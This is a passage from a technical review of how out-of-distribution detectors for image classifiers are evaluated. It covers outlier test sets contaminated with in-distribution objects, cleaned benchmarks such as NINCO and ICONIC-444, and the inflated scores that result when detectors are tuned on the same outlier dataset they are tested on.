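| STL-10 | Nine of ten shared | Mostly the same | Different |
| SVHN | New | Far | Different |

A detector can succeed on SVHN by recognizing either the new content or the new source, and the AUROC doesn't show which one it used. On STL-10, a high AUROC mostly means that the detector has flagged familiar objects as outliers.

### ID objects among the outliers

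Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K contain any ID objects, even in the background. They took 400 random images from each set and searched them by eye for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

They found two kinds of contamination. Sometimes the classes overlap. Places, a collection of scenes, has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases the classes are distinct, but some images contain objects from ImageNet classes. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, and a photograph of the sky may contain an airplane.

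| Test set | Images with ID content | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.703 | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.715 | 54.2% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% | 0.733 | 50.7% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% | 0.792 | 39.5% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 0.809 | 36.3% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 0.840 | 30.5% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 0.866 | 25.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.872 | 24.3% |
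| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.899 | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.988 | 2.4% |

The last two columns are calculated for a perfect detector. It gives every truly foreign image a higher score than every ID image, and it treats an ID object the same way whichever dataset the picture came from. Let $p$ be the share of the outlier set with ID content. To find the AUROC, compare a random image from the outlier set with a random ID image:

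1. With probability $1-p$, the supposed outlier is truly foreign, and the detector ranks the two images correctly.
2. With probability $p$, it shows an ID object. Both scores then come from the same distribution, so the detector is right half the time.

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

For Places, this gives 1 − 0.595/2 ≈ 0.703. A detector that made no mistakes at all would look mediocre.

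At the FPR95 threshold, the perfect detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images and none of the foreign ones, so its FPR95 is $0.95p$.

### What contamination does to real detectors

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR95 on their samples before and after removing the images with ID objects. These are the results for two detectors on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

| Test set | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
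|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

On Places, the detectors were almost tied before cleaning and 7.9 percentage points apart afterwards. On Species, the Mahalanobis detector's error fell by two thirds after cleaning.

The detector's original FPR95 on Species, 49.5%, is lower than the 54.2% that a perfect detector should get, because it accepts contaminated images less often than ordinary ID images. About 43% of the sample was truly foreign, and the detector accepted 16.3% of that, which accounts for 7 of the 49.5 points. The other 42.5 points must come from the 57% with ID objects, so the detector accepted about three quarters of those instead of 95%. An ID object that is small or half hidden is harder to recognize than the main subject of an ImageNet photograph.

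This means that published results can't be corrected with a formula. Subtracting the 54.2 points that contamination should contribute would give the Mahalanobis detector a negative error rate. Correcting the results requires removing the images and running the test again.

Contamination can also reverse a ranking. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of the contaminated images and a share $f$ of the foreign ones, its measured error is

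$$\text{FPR} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose a strong detector recognizes ID objects even in the background, with $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, while a weak one has $a = 0.75$ and $f = 0.40$. With $p = 0.57$, the weak detector has the lower measured error, 60.0% against 62.8%. With $p = 0.05$, the strong detector has the lower error, 23.8% against 41.8%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The ViT correctly recognized the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. An older network, a ResNet-50, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, and the test counted this as a success.

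Such reversals were uncommon among the eleven detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared on Species with this ViT. The Mahalanobis detector, RMDS and ViM were the top three, in the same order, before and after cleaning, and KNN was last both times. Contamination mainly raised the error rates of all eleven detectors.

### NINCO, a set checked image by image

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 natural images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, and the rest come from collections of food, objects and scenes, and from the web.

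The researchers first excluded any class that could reasonably be read as overlapping with an ImageNet class. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but the everyday name also covers the Sumatran one, so Sumatran orangutans can't count as out-of-distribution. The researchers then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to help them remember the 1,000 ID classes. They removed any image with even a partly visible ID object, and any doubtful case. They argue that nobody can automate this step for difficult outliers, because an automatic filter would have to be a detector that already solves the problem.

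For a ViT that takes larger images than the one above, ViM was the best of the eleven detectors on the older test sets and RMDS was sixth, but on NINCO the Mahalanobis detector came first and RMDS second. NINCO has different classes from the older sets and is also cleaner, so either difference could have changed the ranking. Results on cleaned samples of the eleven older sets help to separate these two effects. The table gives mean FPR95 for the same ViT.

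| Detector | Older sets, cleaned | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| ViM | 22.4% | 32.6% |
| RMDS | 25.5% | 31.2% |
| Energy | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| MaxLogit | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| ReAct | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| Relative cosine | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| Cosine | 30.6% | 46.0% |
| KL-Matching | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| MSP | 39.7% | 51.9% |
| KNN | 48.2% | 62.7% |

MaxLogit uses the highest logit. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the Energy score. Relative cosine passes the cosine similarities through a softmax. KL-Matching compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

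Cleaning alone brought the Mahalanobis detector level with ViM and moved RMDS up to third. Apart from ViM, the detectors are in the same order in both columns. For this classifier, most of the change in ranking seems to come from removing ID objects, and less from the new classes. But the margins are thin, with RMDS, Energy, MaxLogit and ReAct within two points of each other on the cleaned sets.

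Even with a clean test set, the choice of outliers can favour a detector. With this ViT, the Mahalanobis detector accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labels as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it labels as bagels. It accepts no California pitcher plants. MSP is much worse on average but has a lower FPR95 on at least eight of the 64 classes. It accepts 46.5% of high heels, for instance, while the Mahalanobis detector accepts 79.8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class along with the mean.

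### Trained classes used as outliers

Contamination can also enter through the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case from scanned documents. With memos as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. Memos turned out to be one of the classifier's training classes, and the detector was fitted on those same memos as examples of ID documents. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

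Balachandran turned this into a test that needs no retraining:

1. Train a simple linear classifier, with the correct labels, to tell the features of ID inputs from those of the supposed outliers, and measure its AUROC on held-out inputs.
2. Fit the Mahalanobis detector and KNN on ID data only, and take the better of their two AUROCs.
3. Flag the pair if the linear classifier reaches at least 0.95 and the better detector stays below 0.65.

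A trained class usually forms its own cluster in the network's features, so a classifier with labels can easily separate it. If that cluster is also part of the detector's in-distribution data, the detector will accept it. In a controlled trial, the test flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked settings and 1 of 32 clean ones.

Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard cases, which combined two ID datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), six outlier sets for each, and two network designs. Only the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outlier set triggered it, with values of 0.953 and 0.635, both barely past the thresholds. Balachandran considers this a false alarm caused by a hard pair. With a ViT, the better detector reached 0.919 on the same pair.

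The standard pairs therefore appear free of this particular fault, but the test does not check whether the outlier images contain ID objects. CIFAR-10 → STL-10 passed on both networks even though the two datasets share classes.

### New content or a new style

The STL-10 result also shows that the detectors respond to more than image content. STL-10's test images are spread evenly over its ten classes, and monkeys are the only class that CIFAR-10 lacks. For a detector that judges content alone, $p$ is therefore 0.9 and the highest possible AUROC is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. The better detector reached 0.803 with the ResNet-50 and 0.767 with the ViT.

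These scores are only possible if the detectors rated many of STL-10's dogs, ships and airplanes as further out of distribution than CIFAR-10's images of the same classes. The linear classifier separated the two datasets perfectly on both networks, so the datasets' features clearly differ. STL-10's original images are larger, at 96 × 96 pixels, and probably stay sharper after resizing.

A detector meant to find new classes raises a false alarm when it flags an unfamiliar kind of photograph of a known class. The same flag could be useful if the detector is meant to warn that the classifier may be unreliable, provided that the classifier makes more mistakes on such photographs.

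Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD* to separate semantic shift, which means new content, from covariate shift, a change in style or source that leaves the correct label unchanged. To test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible, they took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection of the ID data. They found that detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that recent detectors are little better than MSP at recognizing new content.

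NINCO's results are partly consistent with this. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP has a mean FPR95 of 72.4%. Only four of the other ten detectors do better, the best at 62.1%, while ReAct accepts 97.4% of the outliers. With the ViT in the table above, nine of the ten beat MSP, and the Mahalanobis detector almost halves the error. Large gains on new content are therefore possible but depend on the classifier.

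*ImageNet-OOD* is larger than NINCO, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, but its images come from ImageNet-21K. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, point out that many modern networks pretrain on ImageNet-21K and may already have seen similar images, which would inflate their results. The evidence for this is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that also exist in ImageNet-21K with classes that do not, and found that pretraining gave no clearly larger advantage on the classes that overlap.

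### Near and far outliers from one camera

Another way to hold style constant is to take all the pictures with the same equipment. Krumpl and colleagues did this with an industrial sorting machine, in which small objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue background. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, of which 387 are foods, such as nuts, grains and spices, and 57 are other things, such as glass shards and stones.

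The researchers photographed one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run to keep the classes pure. People not involved in the work then inspected 63,936 images and found unexpected objects in 25 (0.04%). Inspectors can't tell similar wheat varieties apart by eye, so the researchers rely on the suppliers for those labels.

The design controls how fine the classes are on both sides. There are four ID tasks: 7 classes of almonds, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 classes of undamaged food. For each task, the outliers fall into groups:

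- Near-OOD images show food from outside the task's ID classes. For the wheat task, this means 375 other classes.
- Far-OOD images show 51 classes of non-food objects, photographed by the same machine.
- Extreme-OOD images are ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures.

The near and far groups therefore differ from the ID data mainly in content, while the extreme group differs in both content and source. The separation is imperfect because the lighting suits food and can overexpose glass. The extreme group may also be slightly contaminated, since ICONIC-444 and ImageNet both include acorns, but one class among the group's 1,522 would hardly affect the results.

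Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 detectors. The table shows AUROCs for seven of them, averaged over the four tasks, two network designs and three training runs.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 |
| KNN | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 |
| MSP | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 |
| SCALE | 0.795 | 0.867 | 0.768 |
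| Energy | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 |

GRAM, the best detector in every group, checks whether features in many layers of the network occur together as they do for ID images. Like ViM, KNN and the Mahalanobis detector, it detects ordinary photographs more easily than stones or glass. But 15 of the 22 detectors do worse on extreme-OOD than on far-OOD, and ten do worse on extreme-OOD than on near-OOD. A wheat classifier that uses the Energy detector, for example, can reject a lentil more easily than a photograph of a street.

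So "near" and "far" describe how the images look to people, while difficulty also depends on the detector. If a suite defines the groups by difficulty, as OpenOOD v1.5 does for ImageNet, a different reference detector might sort the same datasets differently. Sorting by content does not reliably predict difficulty either. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, GRAM accepts 90.6% of wood pellets as in-distribution, although they are far-OOD by definition.

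The ranking also differs from the one on ImageNet. SCALE, a leading detector on ImageNet, is below MSP on average here. The plain Mahalanobis detector ranks 6th of 22 by average AUROC, compared with 17th of 19 on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the uniform images, which produce tidy clusters of features that suit detectors like GRAM and KNN. They also note that researchers often used ImageNet to develop the detectors that reshape activations. The ID data changed along with the outliers, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the difference in ranking.

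Many detectors again fail to improve on the baseline when the source is held constant. Only ten of the other 21 have a higher AUROC than MSP on near-OOD images. GRAM's lead of 0.08 is substantial, but it still accepts 35.7% of near-OOD images at the 95% threshold.

### Whether more datasets repair bad ones

One way to deal with the peculiarities of individual OOD datasets is to use many of them. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, assembled a collection of 200 public datasets called Gbench. Besides familiar sets such as LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, it includes medical scans, satellite images, butterflies and pictures of cracks. They built it to predict a detector's AUROC in new settings where the outliers are unlabelled, by measuring how clearly the detector's scores split into two groups.

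Gbench also shows how much results vary between outlier sets. With a single CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN's AUROC on 150 of the datasets ranged from about 0.57, barely better than chance, to 1.00. A paper that tested ODIN on only three or four of them could have reported almost any AUROC in that range, depending on which datasets it used.

Averaging over many datasets reduces this kind of chance variation, but it does nothing about a fault that they all share. Let $D_i$ be detector A's measured lead over detector B on dataset $i$:

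$$D_i = \delta - b + e_i$$

Here $\delta$ is A's true lead, $b$ is the advantage the shared fault gives B, and $e_i$ is the dataset's random deviation, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ independent datasets has expected value $\delta - b$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so adding datasets reduces the random error but does not change $b$.

For illustration, suppose A's true lead is 0.02, the fault is worth 0.03 to B, and $\sigma$ is 0.08. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the chance of naming the wrong winner is:

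| Datasets | No shared fault | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 60% |
| 16 | 16% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 96% |

Using 200 datasets almost guarantees the right answer unless they share a fault. A shared fault makes the wrong answer almost certain, and the small random error makes that answer look well established.

Datasets often share faults because they come from the same source. Five of the contaminated sets above draw on ImageNet-21K: ImageNet-O, ImageNet-1K-OOD, COOD and both SSB sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues trace much of the contamination in these sets to ImageNet-21K's class labels, which can overlap with those of ImageNet-1K without matching them. For example, ImageNet-21K's "police dog" images mostly show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. On average, 37% of the images in these five sets have ID content, so a perfect detector would average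 an AUROC of about 0.81. Adding a sixth set made in the same way would probably not change that average much.

A fault shared by several datasets may also favour one detector. In the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN came partly from shrunk images, and adding more datasets of shrunk images might only have widened it.

A shared fault does less harm if it affects all detectors equally, since $b$ is then zero and the ranking doesn't change even though the scores are wrong. Contamination in Species affected detectors nearly equally. Shared faults are also less likely in a varied collection like Gbench, because its datasets come from unrelated sources, and faults that favour different detectors partly cancel out. But neither equal effects nor unrelated faults can be assumed without looking at the images.

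Inspecting a sample of each dataset by eye is feasible. Checking 400 images from each of Gbench's 200 datasets would involve 80,000 images, not many more than the 63,936 that Krumpl and colleagues had inspected. With a sample of 400, the estimated share of ID content has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify the worst datasets, but cleaning a dataset worth keeping still requires inspecting every image.

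## Detectors tuned on one outlier dataset and tested on another

Even a clean outlier dataset gives misleading results if researchers use it both to tune and to test a detector. Many detectors have a threshold, settings or weights to choose, and the easiest way to choose them is to try several values on a sample of outliers and keep the best. If that sample comes from the test dataset, the detector may learn to recognise that dataset instead of outliers in general.

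The original versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were both tuned using some outliers from the dataset they were tested on. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) explains that ODIN's inventors retuned it for each dataset pair. A table of results on eight outlier datasets can therefore describe eight differently tuned detectors, although a user can install only one.

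Researchers usually guard against overfitting by tuning on some images and testing on others from the same dataset. Lee and Kang point out that this only rules out memorizing individual images. Suppose every image in an outlier dataset is slightly blurred. A detector that has learned to flag blur will do just as well on the held-out images, but it will miss sharp outliers from other datasets.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which includes tests on skin images with ink marks, still chose each detector's settings separately for each type of outlier. It also showed how much one setting, the choice of network layer, can matter. With most layers, the Mahalanobis detector detected red ink more easily than purple or black ink, but with some layers this advantage disappeared.

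### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed testing with three datasets instead of two. Their procedure, OD-test, uses a source dataset as the ID data, validation outliers for tuning and target outliers for the test:

1. Choose a source dataset and train the detector's model on its training images.
2. Choose an outlier dataset for validation. Fit the threshold and any other settings to separate its images from held-out source images.
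3. Without further changes, test the detector on a third dataset, the target, mixed with an equal number of source test images.
4. Repeat step 3 with every other compatible target, then repeat from step 2 with every other validation dataset.
5. Do the same for every source and average the accuracies.

The sources were MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. Each could also supply outliers for the others, as could NotMNIST (images of letters) and two kinds of noise. Where two datasets shared some classes, Shafaei and colleagues removed those classes from the test.

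A conventional evaluation with these datasets takes 46 tests per method, and OD-test takes 308. The totals fit if four sources have eight outlier datasets each and two have seven, probably because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share too many classes to serve as outliers for each other:

$$4 \times 8 + 2 \times 7 = 46, \qquad 4 \times 8 \times 7 + 2 \times 7 \times 6 = 308$$

The extra factor in the second sum is the number of targets left after one outlier dataset has gone to validation.

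A plain binary classifier, a network that learns to separate source images from validation outliers, failed most clearly. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but when the outliers came from a third dataset, it averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Half of the test images came from the source, so if the classifier still accepted nearly all of those, it flagged only about 36% of the outliers.

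A binary classifier can use anything in an image that separates the two datasets, so its performance can drop a lot when one of them changes. MSP is less exposed because it fits only a threshold. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) warn in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, a later version of the work, that complex models easily overfit to two-dataset tests, and that such tests can give an overly optimistic picture of which method is best.

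ODIN did best on the sources with larger or more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. On the small greyscale images, much simpler methods were competitive, including one that just compared an image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training images. These are old results from old networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50), so the percentages don't show how well current detectors perform, but the three-dataset design works with any network.

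Accuracy in OD-test also depends on whether the threshold suits the new outliers, so it can be low even when the score separates them well from ID images. Suppose all ID images score below 0.3, the validation outliers score about 0.9 and the target outliers score about 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 separates the first two groups perfectly but accepts every target outlier, for an accuracy of 50%. The AUROC on the target is still 1, because every target outlier scores higher than every ID image.

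### How the choice of tuning outliers changes the ranking

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the experiment with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on one outlier dataset at a time and tested them on the others, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as in-distribution datasets. Both detectors' AUROC still varied widely depending on the tuning dataset.

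The best tuning dataset also depended on the target dataset. The best choices for detecting shrunk Tiny ImageNet images included shrunk LSUN images, and the best for detecting FashionMNIST were MNIST and NotMNIST. Tuning worked best when the tuning outliers had a similar format to the target images, regardless of what they showed. So a held-out dataset is only partly independent of the tuning dataset if the two share resizing, colour format or a parent collection.

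Techapanurak and colleagues compared these detectors with their own, which measures the angle between an image's features and a learned direction for each class and has no settings to tune on outliers. On a Wide ResNet, each detector did better in nine comparisons when the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on the target outliers. Their detector did consistently better when the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on other outliers. On a DenseNet, their detector did better in 17 of 18 comparisons even when the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on the target outliers. However, their detector requires retraining the classifier with a different last layer, which lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.0% to 78.5%.

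Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found the same sensitivity in newer detectors. They also tried to avoid the problem by tuning on some of the ID classes:

1. Remove a few randomly chosen classes from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as outliers for that classifier.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the settings with the best average AUROC.
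4. Use those settings with the original classifier, which has learned all the classes.

They compared this with tuning on noise images and on in-distribution images with tiny changes that increase the classifier's error. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10. VRA and PLF reshape the network's activations, as ReAct and ASH do, but have more settings.

| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered ID images | Tuned on removed classes |
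|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.654 | 0.780 | 0.787 |

ASH ranks first after tuning on noise and last after tuning on removed classes, while PLF goes from fourth to first. Detectors with more settings generally vary more, but ReAct has only one setting and its AUROC still changes by 0.084.

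Removed classes are not always a good substitute for real outliers. With PLF on ImageNet-1K, tuning on removed classes gave a better result than tuning on OpenOOD's outliers for near-OOD data (0.781 against 0.768) but a worse one for far-OOD data (0.919 against 0.953). The method also requires training many extra classifiers.

In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues set aside outliers for tuning from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. Both datasets also supply test images. The tuning images are separate from the test images, but a detector can still learn to recognise the dataset they share.

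### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang measured how much of a tuned detector's apparent gain comes from recognising the dataset. They split the ID images and each outlier dataset into a fitting half and a test half, and compared two protocols:

- The within protocol fits the detector on the target dataset's fitting half and tests it on the other half.
- The hold-out protocol fits it on the fitting halves of all the other outlier datasets and tests it on the same images as before.

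Both protocols use the same ID images. If $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ are the two AUROCs for target $t$, the inflation is their average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

They applied this to 11 public ImageNet-1K classifiers, including recent transformers, with five outlier datasets. They also trained six network designs on CIFAR-100, three times each, and used six outlier datasets. For a starting point that no outliers had influenced, they used a score with nothing to tune, VarRatio:

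$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed from features of normalized length.

They then fitted increasingly flexible detectors. Some combined 13 measurements, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two highest logits, and others used all the network's features. The "reported" columns give the AUROC that a paper would normally print.

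| What the outliers determine | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, from OpenOOD's tuning dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, from the target dataset | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Linear combination of 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
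| Small network on 13 measurements | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Linear combination of all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear combination of all features appears to beat VarRatio by 0.098, but only about a quarter of that gain remains on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061. Without the second row, the reported ranking on CIFAR-100 is the exact reverse of the held-out ranking.

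The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. With all features on ImageNet, the reported FPR95 is 5.0%, but on an unseen dataset it is 35.3%, so the detector accepts more than one in three out-of-distribution images instead of one in twenty. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 26.2% and 79.8%.

### What the fitted detectors learn

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorizes its training examples, doesn't explain most of the inflation. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang kept the 13 measurements fixed and increased the parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The inflation rose only from 0.019 to 0.036, and the held-out AUROC barely changed.

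A more important factor is whether the detector can identify which class an image is near. Each image has a list of Mahalanobis distances, one per class. Photographs of striped textures, for instance, might lie near ImageNet's zebra class. A detector fitted on them could learn to treat nearness to "zebra" as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution. That would help it detect other images from the same collection, but not out-of-distribution images of plants.

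To test this, Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to the list in its normal order and to the list sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps all the numbers but hides which class each belongs to. Sorting reduced the inflation from 0.083 to 0.031 on ImageNet and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100, and the inflation fell on all 17 networks.

They also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear detector:

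1. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of outlier dataset $t$, measured in units of the data's spread.
2. A detector fitted on $t$ points along $\Delta_t$, so it separates the two averages by the full length $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$.
3. A detector fitted on the other outlier datasets points along their average displacement. If that lies at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, the separation is only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$.
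4. The difference is

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the displacement has length 2 and the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The within protocol then gives an AUROC of about 0.92. If the other datasets point 60° away, the separation on the unseen dataset falls to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76. If they point 26° away, the separation falls only to 1.8 and the AUROC to 0.90. Hiding the class labels brings the directions closer together, because two outlier datasets that lie near different classes can then look alike to the detector.

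Across 274 combinations of network and input on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. A researcher can compute these predictions from the fitting images alone. The formula assumes that the in-distribution data and the outliers have the same spread, and strictly applies only to linear detectors.

### More outlier datasets in the fit

OD-test tunes detectors on one outlier dataset, while the hold-out protocol tunes them on all but one. Lee and Kang also tried tuning on numbers of datasets between these two, with both the sorted and unsorted lists of distances. The table gives the inflation.

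| Outlier datasets in the fit | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.106 | 0.085 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.184 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.068 | 0.168 |

On both benchmarks, the inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets tested, so it is unclear how much further it would fall with more. On ImageNet, the detector with unsorted distances needed three outlier datasets to outperform VarRatio, which uses none, on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, it still scored lower than VarRatio even with five (0.761 against 0.808).

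### Tuning a single constant

Tuning one constant on OpenOOD's designated dataset caused no measurable inflation. The constant sets how much weight the variance of the distances gets relative to the distance to the nearest class. The average inflation was −0.0002 on ImageNet and 0.0001 on CIFAR-100, and it was within 0.003 of zero for every ImageNet classifier. Tuning also raised the detector's ImageNet average to 0.894, from about 0.873 with the constant at zero, which gives Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis detector.

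The designated dataset is also one of the five or six test datasets, so this isn't a pure hold-out test. The result suggests that tuning a single setting leaves little room to overfit to one outlier dataset, provided that the tuning outliers are realistic. It doesn't show that a single setting can safely be tuned on any outliers. ReAct and ASH each have one setting, and in experiments by Mondal and colleagues its best value depended heavily on the tuning images, although those were artificial.

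Choosing the constant without any outliers would be even better. Lee and Kang tried to do this by removing ID classes, but on CIFAR-100 this method did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they removed.

### Pairs and triples

A list of ordered dataset pairs is enough to evaluate a detector that never uses outliers. If a detector is tuned on outliers, the tuning dataset is a third choice, so the list should contain triples of a source dataset, a validation outlier dataset and a target outlier dataset. When each of the $n$ datasets can fill any of the roles, there are $n(n-1)$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)$ triples.

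| Datasets | Ordered pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |

The computation grows more slowly than the number of triples. Twenty datasets need 20 trained models and one round of tuning for each of the 380 combinations of source and validation dataset, and the rest is scoring. Lee and Kang's hold-out protocol takes less computation because it pools the remaining outlier datasets, so each pair needs one fit and one test. It estimates how well a detector does when varied outliers are available for tuning, while OD-test estimates how well it does after tuning on a single outlier dataset.

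Whether a detector needs triples depends on how someone sets it up:

| Detector | What outliers determine | Collection needed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | Pairs |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | Nothing | Pairs |
| Typicality test | Nothing | Pairs |
| ODIN as first published | Temperature and pixel shift | Triples |
| Mahalanobis as first published | Pixel shift and layer weights | Triples |
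| VRA and PLF | Three and seven settings | Triples |

The first three rows apply when researchers report AUROC or set the threshold from ID data. OD-test uses outliers to set the threshold, so even MSP needs triples. ODIN needs only pairs if its settings are fixed in advance, as in *OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets* (2021), the first version of the paper by Tajwar and colleagues.

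Using a detector's default settings can hide earlier tuning. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) warns that these defaults usually suit a classifier trained in the standard way, which can bias comparisons. The detector's developers may also have chosen the defaults using the same outlier datasets that a benchmark uses. A test on dataset pairs would then favour the detector even though nobody retuned it.

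Tuned and untuned detectors can share one table of triples, since an untuned detector gets the same AUROC for every validation dataset. Comparing them on pairs gives the tuned detector an unfair advantage. Lee and Kang deliberately gave four rival detectors this advantage by using the constants that worked best on the test datasets. The best of the four still averaged 0.860 on ImageNet, against 0.891 for VarRatio, and tuning on separate validation datasets could not have reversed that result.

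### Applications with real outliers

Some users do know which outliers to expect. The operator of a food-sorting machine, for example, can photograph the stones and glass shards that turn up among the nuts. If later stones come from the same source, the operator wants a detector that recognises that source, and the within protocol measures how well it does so. Shafaei and colleagues also allow that users may take into account how common outliers are and how much harm they do.

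A rough calculation with Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 results shows how much known outliers can be worth. VarRatio accepts 72.7% of outliers at the usual threshold, while the linear detector on all features accepts 26.2% of those from the source it was fitted on. Suppose, pessimistically, that it accepts every outlier from any other source. If a share $q$ of all outliers comes from the known source, the fitted detector misses fewer overall when

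$$0.262\,q + (1-q) < 0.727$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 37%. An operator who sees mostly familiar stones should use the photographs. If an unfamiliar object would do much more damage than a stone, the break-even share is higher.

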